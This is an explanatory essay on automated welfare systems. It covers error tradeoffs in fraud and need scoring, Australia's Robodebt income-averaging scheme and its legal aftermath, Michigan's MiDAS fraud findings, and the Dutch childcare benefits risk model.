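# What automated welfare allocation failures reveal about AI systems that distribute resources to people

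## What do automated welfare systems decide, and what counts as an error?

Governments have used computers to run welfare programmes since at least the 1960s. At first the computers stored files and printed letters. Software now calculates how much people should receive, searches for overpayments and fraud, ranks people for scarce housing and selects families for officials to visit. An *allocator* is an automated system that decides, or strongly influences, who gets public help, how much they get, who must repay it, or whom officials investigate. A *claimant* is anyone who applies for or receives public help, or whose case an allocator scores.

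Some automated welfare systems have done serious harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed people for debts they did not owe, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal the authorities falsely accused many families of fraud. Other systems have a disputed record, including the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child abuse and neglect in one Pennsylvania county. Knowing which task the software performed helps in judging any of these systems, because errors in one task can be very different from errors in another.

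### Four jobs

The oldest job is calculating an *entitlement*: what the law gives a person once officials have established the facts. Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, set out the formula behind Dutch disability insurance:

degree of disability = (1 − what the person could earn now ÷ what the person earned before) × 100

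The scheme pays nothing for a degree of disability below 35%. Above that, benefits rise in steps, and anyone between 35% and 45% receives 28% of former earnings. A hypothetical worker who earned €800 a week and could now earn €480 has a 40% degree of disability and receives €224 a week.

Software that detects overpayment or fraud checks payments that the agency has made or is about to make. It compares claims with other records, or looks for patterns that resemble past fraud. *AI and the Future of Social Protection in OECD Countries* (OECD, 2025) describes a Brazilian system that speeds up the identification of beneficiaries who have died, and a Korean one that picks out health facilities whose claims are probably fraudulent.

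When there are too few homes, calculating what people are entitled to cannot house them all, so homelessness services rank them. Services in more than a thousand North American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, whose answers add up to a *need score*, meant to measure how much help a person requires. A *priority rule* then turns scores and facts into an order of who comes first. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, point out that homelessness services put the most vulnerable households first, while medical triage often favours the patients who would gain most from treatment. These two rules would put the same people, with the same scores, in a different order.

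Agencies choose whom to investigate using a *risk score*, which estimates the likelihood of a hidden or future event, such as fraud or a child's removal from home. A high score is a reason to investigate a case, not a finding about the person, so an agency that stops payments because of a score alone has skipped the investigation that the score was supposed to start.

### Fixed rules and learned models

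A fixed-rule system follows instructions that people wrote, such as paying a set amount to a household with two children and an income below a certain level. To build a learned model, developers choose an outcome to predict, collect thousands of past cases, and use a statistical procedure to find which facts about a person are associated with that outcome and how much weight to give each one. They can also train a model to imitate officials' past decisions, in which case it may reproduce the officials' prejudices as well as their expertise.

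Entitlement calculation runs almost entirely on fixed rules, because benefit law is often written in if-then form. Overpayment checks can be just as simple, with the agency opening a case when two records disagree, though fraud detection increasingly uses learned models. Need scores usually come from points that people assigned to questionnaire answers. Learned risk scores most naturally suit choosing whom to investigate, where the agency has to estimate something that is hidden or has not happened yet.

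Systems that apply fixed rules can fail as well as those that make predictions. Robodebt, for example, ran on arithmetic. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, lists several ways rule-based software goes wrong. Programmers make mistakes when they translate policy into code, and where the policy is vague, they decide what it means without the authority to do so. Sometimes the software has bugs. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years on evidence from a faulty computer system. When a misread rule is written into a program, it harms everyone the program is applied to, not just the people in one official's caseload. Staff may also have less reason to doubt a calculation than a prediction, since people expect predictions to be wrong sometimes.

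### Two kinds of error

A *false positive* is a person whom the system wrongly flags, charges or sends for investigation. A *false negative* is a person whom it wrongly passes over despite real fraud, danger or need. The number of each depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of the population in which the fraud, danger or need is actually present.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 claimants are committing fraud, a base rate of 2%. A model flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of the honest ones.

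| | Committing fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 (false positives) | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 947 of 1,000 people correctly, but three in four of the people it flags are honest. A model that never flagged anyone would classify 980 correctly. The share of flagged people who are honest rises as fraud becomes rarer. If 20% of people committed fraud, the same model would make 160 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, so only one in five flagged people would be honest.

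Moving the cut-off mostly exchanges one error for the other. If a lower cut-off catches 19 of the 20 frauds but flags 20% of honest claimants, the agency finds three more frauds and flags 147 more honest people.

Different people bear these errors. A wrongly flagged claimant may lose income for weeks while trying to prove that nothing is wrong, whereas the cost of four undetected frauds is spread over all taxpayers. If the same table described children in danger, the four would be children left at home with someone who hurts them, and the 49 would be innocent families under investigation. If it described urgent need for housing, the four would stay on the street, and some of the 49 would take places that others needed more. No single weighting of the two errors suits all these cases. The OECD researchers suggest that tolerance of false positives will be higher when a flag only sets the order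 in which emergency calls are answered than when it leads to severe action.

Error rates can also differ between groups. Garcia-Gomez and colleagues cite research on US disability insurance that found a substantially higher rate of false rejections for women, apparently because assessors overestimated women's chances of finding work.

A real agency never sees the whole table. It investigates the 65 people it flagged and learns little about the other 935, so its records omit false negatives unless it also checks some unflagged cases. No database has a column for "truly committing fraud" either, so the model's makers have to use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as past spending in place of illness, or arrests in place of crimes. Police miss many crimes and choose which of the others to make arrests for, so a model that predicts arrests perfectly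 would still be partly a model of police behaviour.

### Three ways to fail

An automated welfare system can apply the law wrongly even when it runs exactly as its programmers intended. The designers of the Dutch student finance system based its algorithm for travel expenses on one interpretation of the law, which the administrative court rejected. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) presents this as a sign of how much power designers hold. Errors of this kind are judged against the statute and don't involve prediction.

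An automated welfare system can also predict badly. Its data may be sparse or outdated, or it may use a proxy that no longer reflects what it is meant to measure. Its predictions have to be checked against what happened to people, because a system can comply with every statute and still predict badly.

The last possibility is that the allocator works as intended but its aim is unjust. The Dutch disability formula shows how hard it can be to decide whether an aim is unjust. A second worker who earned €500 a week and could now earn €350 would have a degree of disability of 30%. The scheme would pay this worker nothing, even though he or she can now earn less than the worker above, who receives €224. The software has applied the formula correctly. The scheme insures lost earnings, and people who think it should relieve hardship disagree with the legislature about its purpose, which better code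 or data cannot resolve.

Outsiders cannot always tell whether an algorithm has a bad goal or uses a bad proxy for a good one. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses a health-care algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost. The usual account is that the developers wanted to find the sickest patients and chose a poor proxy for sickness. If the health system instead wanted to cut costs, the prediction suited that goal, and the problem was the goal itself.

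### What officials did before, and what automation removes

Before computers, officials did all four jobs, and the law usually left some decisions to them. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term *street-level bureaucrats* for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and sanctions. He argued in 1980 that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

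Discretion of this kind could be humane or appalling. Bovens and Zouridis describe the old Dutch student grants office, where officials knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. The same office could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

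Modern disability hearings are far more formal, but still uneven. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), an audit for the US Congress, estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could differ by as much as 46 percentage points between judges near the top and bottom of the range, holding other measured factors constant. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covered 1,062 judges, whose raw rates of granting benefits in fiscal year 2023 ran from 6% to 95%. In one office, one judge granted 91% of cases and another granted 21%.

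The inspector general cautions that an extreme rate does not by itself show error, and reports that the body reviewing the outlying judges' decisions found them generally accurate. This is only partly reassuring, because if reviewers can accept most decisions from judges at both ends of the range, then the law gives judges wide discretion, and what a claimant receives depends in part on which judge hears the case. The first stage has the same problem. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, estimated that about 23% of applicants were on the margin of entry, where the award can depend on which examiner takes the file.

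This unevenness is one reason to automate. Another is volume. The US Social Security Administration received more than 2.5 million disability claims in fiscal year 2016, and claimants lodged some 60,000 more appeals that year than its judges disposed of. Examiners differ in speed as well as generosity, and they differ enough in speed that *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) could use the differences to measure how waiting affects applicants' later employment. Software is fast, costs little per case, and gives two people with identical facts the same answer. It cannot see whether an applicant came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported the whole decision. Most of the errors arose where support was incomplete and staff relied on it too heavily. However, only 40% of respondents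 in a 27-country OECD survey thought that using AI to process and approve applications was good for the people who use the services.

Automating a decision removes human judgment about cases that nobody foresaw. In one US system for allocating home care, a form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that a certain person had none, because the person was an amputee. Someone deciding the case in person would have seen the absurdity at once. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) draws on a theory that an official can think about a novel case when it arrives, while an algorithm can adjust only afterwards, through new data. Human discretion can also follow a pattern. *Discretionary Trees* (2023), a study of homelessness caseworkers, found that they departed from the standard decision quite consistently, mostly for less vulnerable households. These departures were in line with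 statistical predictions of who would benefit, which the caseworkers had never seen. *Automated decision making* (2025), from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, gives legislative drafters the rule of thumb that the more a decision calls for human cognition, the riskier it is to automate.

Some schemes combine automated rules with human judgment. In the Dutch disability system, one of the most rule-based in the world, an algorithm lists jobs that the applicant could supposedly still do. An assessor may strike out unrealistic ones, for instance because of the applicant's mental health, which the algorithm cannot take into account. Striking out a job can raise the benefit. Garcia-Gomez and colleagues found that assessors used this power relatively more often to help lower-wage applicants, perhaps because the formula puts them at a disadvantage. They also found that around a quarter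 of assessors were more lenient than average with one wage group and stricter than average with another, so an applicant's benefit still depends partly on which assessor they get.

Full automation removes that luck but not discretion. By the early 1980s the Dutch student grants officials were mostly pressing a button to accept the computer's proposals, and after a new law in 1986 a person looked at an application only if the student formally objected. Somebody still had to decide what counted as parental income or a travel expense. Bovens and Zouridis argue that this power passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, whom students never met and whose choices parliament seldom examined. A designer's reading of a vague term applied to every student in the country, not just those who came to one official's office.

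## How did Robodebt charge people with debts they did not owe?

Australia pays unemployment, student and parenting benefits every two weeks through an agency called Centrelink. Recipients who have a job report what they earned in each fortnight, and Centrelink reduces their payments accordingly. Between July 2015 and November 2019, Centrelink's parent body, the Department of Human Services, ran an automated scheme to find people who had reported too little income and make them repay the excess benefits. Officials called the scheme the Online Compliance Intervention, but the public knew it as Robodebt.

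The department claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in a class action over the scheme, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). During the case, the government admitted that debts based on the scheme's method of estimating income had no proper legal basis.

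### From a tax record to a demand

The method was called income averaging. The 2021 judgment explains it, as does NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) on six people connected with the scheme. The process went like this:

1. The department obtained a person's total employment income for a tax year from the Australian Taxation Office.
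2. Software divided the total by 26, as though the person had earned the same amount in every fortnight of the year.
3. For each fortnight on benefit, the software compared this average with the income that the person had reported at the time.
4. Where the average was higher, the department wrote to the person and asked for evidence to explain the gap.
5. If the person did not reply, or could not disprove the gap, the department recalculated the benefit from the average and demanded the difference.
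6. The department collected the money by cutting current benefits, seizing tax refunds, taking money from bank accounts and using private debt collectors.

The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips from a job that had ended five years earlier. If the person didn't reply, the department treated the debt as confirmed, even when they had moved house and never received the letter.

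### Why the average gives the wrong answer

The Social Security Act required Centrelink to assess what a person had actually earned or received in each fortnight, which an annual total does not show.

Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. (The real rules varied between benefits and were more complicated.) A claimant earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, at A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, and claims nothing. Then the job ends. For the other 13 fortnights the claimant has no earnings, truthfully reports none, and receives the full benefit. The claimant owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt:

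A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 assumed income per fortnight

(A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.50 = A$425 assumed overpayment per fortnight

A$425 × 13 = A$5,525 demanded

Averaging can also produce the correct debt. A second claimant earns A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claims benefit for the last 13 fortnights and hides the wages. Centrelink has overpaid this person by A$425 a fortnight, so the correct debt is A$5,525. The table adds a third claimant, who finds work every other fortnight and reports all of it.

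| Pattern of earnings (A$26,000 in total) | Fortnights on benefit | Reports to Centrelink | Debt from averaging | True debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights | Last 13 | Correct | A$5,525 | A$0 |
| A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights | Last 13 | Hid all wages | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| A$2,000 every other fortnight | All 26 | Correct | A$5,525 | A$0 |

All three have the same tax record, so no calculation that starts from the annual total can distinguish the two honest people from the dishonest one. Averaging can also undercharge people. Someone who worked only during the 13 fortnights on benefit, earned A$2,000 in each and reported nothing should repay A$925 a fortnight, or the whole benefit if it was smaller. Averaging would charge this person A$425 a fortnight.

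How often averaging was right therefore depended on how many claimants had steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on this question for the public inquiry into Robodebt, gave figures in an article for Austaxpolicy. Among people with earnings, income was stable across the tax year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of those on the main unemployment and adult student benefits, and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of people with variable incomes had periods when they earned more than A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

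Government policy had encouraged this pattern. Whiteford counted more than 20 changes to the law since 1980 that were meant to get people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. Students were especially at risk because the Australian tax year begins in July and the academic year usually begins around January. A student who worked full-time until December and then enrolled would closely resemble the first claimant in the table.

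These figures don't show how many of the 433,000 people owed something, because the government cancelled their debts instead of recalculating them. In a separate group, officials had replaced the averaged figure with one based on other evidence. About 13,000 people in that group had paid more than they owed, while others owed at least as much as they had paid. The A$1.763 billion is best read as the value of debts that the government had no right to claim on the evidence it used. Some of those debts may have been partly or wholly correct by chance.

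### The warning of 2014

In late 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Human Services proposed it to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. That department's lawyers replied that the Act required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply with it. Its policy staff added that averaging might produce incorrect debt amounts.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a later judgment in the class action, quotes the inquiry's account of what happened next. In February 2015 officials sent ministers a memo saying the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and told the two departments to develop the proposal, including the legal changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet paper saying no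 legislation was necessary. The paper did not mention averaging and said, "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated."

Cabinet's budget committee approved the plan on 25 March. It was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

By the end of 2016, newspapers, claimants and lawyers were criticising the scheme, and in January 2017 the department paused it to make improvements. In April, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported that the scheme complied with the law. The department then resumed the scheme and continued it despite many tribunal decisions against averaging. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the Act. Two months later,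 the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

### Amato and Prygodicz

By then Deanna Amato's court case was close to a hearing. She had worked full-time for the first six months of a tax year and then claimed a student benefit. Averaging spread her wages across the whole year and produced a debt of A$2,754. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019), Centrelink sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived and never spoke to her. She no longer received benefits and had no duty to update her address. She learned of the debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87.

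Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for Amato in the Federal Court that June. The government refunded the money and then, The Canberra Times reported, conceded the case about a week before the hearing. It also agreed that it had been wrong to add a 10% penalty to the debt. In orders both sides accepted on 27 November 2019, the court called the conclusion that she owed a debt "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. Amato received A$92 in interest.

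Because both sides agreed to the orders, no judge heard full argument about averaging. The case still mattered to everyone whose debt had been calculated the same way. Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, had become the lead applicant in a class action eight days earlier. The government settled the class action in 2021 for A$112 million, in addition to cancelling the debts and refunding what it had collected.

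Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved that settlement, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits do not have a steady income. But he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

In 2022, a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. The commission released thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the 2021 settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The government settled again, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026.

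The government must now pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is for compensation. People from whom it collected averaged debts can take A$1,750 without proving a loss. Those who never paid can take A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to it. Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts.

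About 125,000 people will share the compensation, or roughly A$3,800 each before deductions, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September 2026 parliament passed a law to stop the payments from counting as income and potentially reducing recipients' benefits. The court heard evidence that the fixed payments would finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028. The company that helped to fund the litigation has appealed over its share, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1.7 billion the whole package was supposed to save.

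### What the Royal Commission recommended

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry into Robodebt. Its July 2023 report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither gave accurate results nor complied with the Act. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in LSJ, a magazine for lawyers). She thought the government should have ended or drastically changed it at the start of 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but it ran for almost three more years.

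Most of her recommendations concerned government in general, such as how officials prepare budget proposals and how agencies deal with the Ombudsman, but two were about automation. She asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services, and to have a new or existing body monitor and audit automated decisions. According to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, the auditors would examine the technical side of these systems and whether they were fair, unbiased and easy to use.

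The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Its commitment on automation was fairly weak. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government would "consider" drafting a legal framework and setting up an auditing agency. An April 2026 opinion article in The New Daily complained that neither existed yet. But NACC reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and the Ombudsman. These changes would make it harder for officials to hide a legal problem in another Cabinet paper, though they would not by themselves bring anyone in to examine how an automated scheme treats claimants.

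### The corruption findings

Holmes also referred six people to the NACC in a sealed chapter. The NACC at first decided not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the head of the NACC had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an independent former judge recommended an investigation. Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner, led the investigation and published the results on 11 March 2026.

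Kilgour found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, told colleagues at the Department of Social Services in February 2015 that the revised plan would not involve averaging. He also removed the reference to averaging from the draft Cabinet paper. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The Ombudsman's favourable report, which the government could cite as independent support for Robodebt, was therefore based partly on false information.

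The NACC did not refer either of them for prosecution. Withnell had admitted to investigators that he rewrote the proposal to make it look as though there would be no averaging, and that he always knew there would be. Witnesses must answer the NACC's questions, but prosecutors cannot use these admissions in a criminal trial. The NACC thought reasonable doubt would remain without them.

The other four people had not acted corruptly, according to the report. They were Morrison, the former department head Kathryn Campbell, the department's chief lawyer Annette Musolino, and Catherine Halbert, a senior official at the Department of Social Services.

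The two inquiries disagree about Morrison's responsibility. Holmes reasoned that Morrison had read in February 2015 that the plan needed new legislation, and a few weeks later took a paper to Cabinet indicating that it did not. In Holmes's view, he should have asked why, and by failing to do so he "allowed Cabinet to be misled". Kilgour replied that departments often changed their positions as a proposal developed. The paper was one of 51 in a single budget submission, and the departments had vouched for its accuracy. She did not accept that Morrison should have realised it was misleading, and blamed the departments for failing to advise him properly.

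In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the report had cleared him of misleading Cabinet. He expressed sympathy for the people the scheme had harmed, and said the failures during his time as minister came from officials who gave ministers inaccurate advice.

Kilgour's explanation of how a busy minister might miss the contradiction is plausible. It also means a minister could personally approve a warning about the law, see the warning disappear, and have no duty to ask what had happened to it. If Cabinet government works that way, the accuracy of what officials write is almost the only safeguard.

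Withnell's deception may also have mattered less than it seems. NACC found that the two colleagues he misled must have realised by 25 March that the plan did involve averaging. By then they had come to believe that it needed no new law. The legal objection disappeared partly because of the deception and partly because people who knew the facts changed their minds.

### What the software changed

Witnesses told the NACC that Centrelink's compliance officers had used averaging "as a last resort" long before Robodebt, though several officials had told the Royal Commission that they knew of no such practice. An officer would usually try to contact the person, then look for information from employers and other third parties, and would average the annual figure only if these steps failed. Robodebt kept the averaging but removed the officer's search for information.

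Two of the officials who developed the scheme, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, said they saw no difference in principle between the old practice and the new one. Both inquiries accepted that the officials honestly believed this. Ryman and Britton were right that dividing by 26 is no more accurate when a person does it, so a debt that an officer calculated from an average alone would have had the same flaw as Amato's.

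The search made a great difference because an officer who found the payslips did not need the average. It was also the slow and expensive part of the work. The February 2015 memo projected 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion. NACC concluded that the departments involved must have understood that only automatic averaging could produce those savings. Keeping the search would have made Robodebt far more accurate, but the scheme could not then have produced the savings on which Cabinet based its approval.

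The software let officials apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and it removed the employee who might have noticed that a claimant had worked full-time until December and then become a student. Officials had chosen the rule and decided that failing to respond would count against the claimant. Some of them concealed the legal problem, and others continued the scheme after tribunals had pointed it out. Checking the code for bugs would not have revealed the problem, because the program did the calculation its designers wanted.

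### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The US state of Michigan had already tried something similar with unemployment insurance. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost around US$50 million. The state wanted it to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In October 2013 MiDAS began to decide fraud cases by itself. It also searched six years of old claims, some from 2007.

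Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that no employee had double-checked the system's conclusions and that the system had automatically added large fines and penalties. An accusation of fraud is more serious than Robodebt's claim that a person owed money, because fraud involves an intention to deceive, while a debt can result from an honest mistake. A mismatch between two records is poor evidence of intent.

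Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud. The 93% figure covers only the cases reviewed by then, though people often quote it as the error rate of the whole system. Even if the other 31,206 findings had all been correct, 39% of the total would have been wrong. The Ford School puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, which suggests that the true rate was closer to three in four.

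An earlier audit had similar results. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. People with good cases are more likely to appeal, so the share overturned on appeal probably overstates the overall error rate. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so some of them missed the deadline to appeal.

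A car workers' union, a legal centre and several accused people settled one lawsuit with the state in early 2017. The agency then reviewed more of its old cases and announced US$20.8 million in refunds. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. The claimants said that the state had seized their wages and tax refunds without due process, meaning a fair procedure before the government takes something from a person. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that it did not have to pay damages in the summer of 2022, and that the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement that October. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. The settlement excluded people whose money the state had first taken before a cut-off date.

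When Michigan's staff finally reviewed fraud findings, they reversed nearly all of them. A routine check before each accusation would probably have prevented much of the harm there, but it might have achieved less in Australia. An official who shared Ryman and Britton's view of averaging could have looked at the first claimant in the table, seen that no reply had arrived, and approved the A$5,525 debt. To catch the error, the official would have needed an instruction to find the payslips and enough time to do it.

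## How did Dutch fraud-risk models select people for investigation?

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of defrauding the scheme in the 2010s. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Whereas Robodebt applied one faulty formula to everyone it checked, the Dutch authority also used a statistical model to choose whom to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

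The model is the best-known part of the scandal, but it did only part of the damage. A high score brought a family to an official's attention. The size of the debt that followed ruined many families, and it depended on how officials interpreted the law.

### A benefit paid in advance

The scheme, which began in 2005, reimburses parents who work or study for part of what they pay a registered day-care centre. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that it covers up to 96% of the cost for families on low incomes and 33.3% for families on high incomes. Parents pay the rest, known as the personal contribution. The authority pays the benefit in advance and works out the final amount later, so a family that earns more than it expected may have to return some money without having done anything wrong.

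From 2011 the government enforced the rules much more harshly. If a parent had paid the personal contribution late or only in part, or if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, the authority could reclaim the whole benefit and stop all future payments.

Suppose day care costs €15,000 a year. A parent on a low income receives 96% of this, or €14,400, and should contribute €600 but pays only €400. A proportionate correction would count only the €14,800 that the day-care centre actually received:

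€14,800 × 0.96 = €14,208 benefit due

€14,400 − €14,208 = €192 to repay

Under the all-or-nothing reading, the parent had to repay €14,400, or 75 times as much. A parent on a high income who made the same mistake would have repaid €4,995, because their benefit was smaller. The families least able to pay therefore had to repay the most.

Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for disputes over benefits, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years. Only in October 2019 did it accept that the authority could consider the size of the mistake.

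### The risk classification model

In 2013 the authority began to score applications and renewals with its risk classification model. The developers had drawn up several dozen risk factors after comparing past applications that officials considered correct with those they considered incorrect. An application earned points for each factor it met, with some factors worth more than others, and the total was its risk score. Applications that more closely resembled past incorrect ones therefore scored higher. Amnesty describes the model as self-learning, meaning that it could change how it worked as new cases came in, without a programmer changing it.

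Software approved the low-scoring applications. The highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant for review, and the authority suspended those families' payments before anyone had looked into their cases.

Civil servants could see that a score was high but not why. They could ask parents for more evidence and label them as fraudsters however small the error was. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer, and even a helpful official could not have told them why the model had picked them.

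The model estimated the risk that an application was inaccurate, which could mean only that a signature was missing. The authority called this work supervision rather than fraud monitoring. Amnesty thinks the distinction makes little difference, because the authority's 2016 policy documents treated supervision as a way to catch both errors and fraud early. The risk score was the first step in a process that could end with an accusation of fraud.

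The citizenship input recorded only whether an applicant was Dutch. When Amnesty objected to it, the Dutch government replied that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. This is a weak defence, because the model gave foreigners higher scores than Dutch citizens with otherwise identical applications, even though it did not distinguish between Ghanaians and Germans.

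### What the model did not cause

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, says it is still unclear how much of the harm came from the model. Amnesty's report is about the model but does not claim that all the harm was connected with it.

If the authority had chosen families by lottery instead of using the model, the parent in the example would still have owed €14,400 once an official noticed the missing €200. If it had kept the model but read the law proportionately, the parent would have gone without the benefit for a while, sent in documents, and repaid €192. Going without the benefit is serious for a family with little money, and worse if the model picked the family partly because a parent was foreign, but the family would probably not have lost its home.

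Officials also selected people by hand, and switching off the model would not have stopped this. When they suspected fraud by some people of a particular nationality, they searched their databases for everyone else who held it. In one case Amnesty describes, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led the authority to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. At least 5,897 of them, or about 98%, were investigated because they shared a nationality with the suspects. Some civil servants referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

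Officials could then give the families they had labelled as fraudsters a further label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence". The authority applied it by default to those who had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total. Nobody checked what the parents had intended. As with Michigan's automatic fraud findings, officials inferred dishonesty from a number that had little to do with it. The parent in the example would have passed both thresholds because of a €200 shortfall. People with this label could not repay in instalments, so families with some of the largest debts had to repay everything at once. The authority had adopted the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

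The authority also had a financial motive. It had to show that its new fraud-detection methods paid for themselves, and it did this by recovering money from the people it accused. Clearing a family did not help the programme meet its target.

### Selection by origin

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018, and NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* reports the results. On average, the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for some form of supervision as parents of Dutch descent. In 2014, the risk classification model was eight times as likely to pick people of foreign descent for further checks. The authority was also seven times as likely to give them the "intent or gross negligence" label, and in 2018 it was still five times as likely to do so.

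These ratios do not by themselves show why the groups differed. The institute counted people by descent, while the model's input was citizenship, and many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens. Other inputs that correlate with migrant background, such as income, may therefore have contributed. The figures for the label also differed between groups, even though its thresholds did not mention nationality. Only people whom the authority had already selected and accused could receive the label, and those who had received a lot of benefit were more likely to get it. A rule based on sums of money can carry forward a bias from earlier in the process, and add to it if one group is poorer.

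The institute thought the differences were large enough to create a legal suspicion of discrimination. When parents bring a complaint, the burden of proof therefore shifts to the authority, which has to show in each case that it did not discriminate. This matters because parents had no access to the model or to other applicants' scores.

### The regulator, the resignation and the cost

Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from a July 2020 report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the country's privacy regulator. The regulator established that the model used citizenship and that officials searched for applicants by nationality, and it found these practices unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

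In 2016 and 2017 four public bodies, including the National Ombudsman and the Court of Audit, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017 the Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The scandal became public in 2018, but parliament did not appoint a committee of inquiry until July 2020. The committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December, and the whole cabinet resigned a month later. The cabinet also admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate people with foreign or dual nationality.

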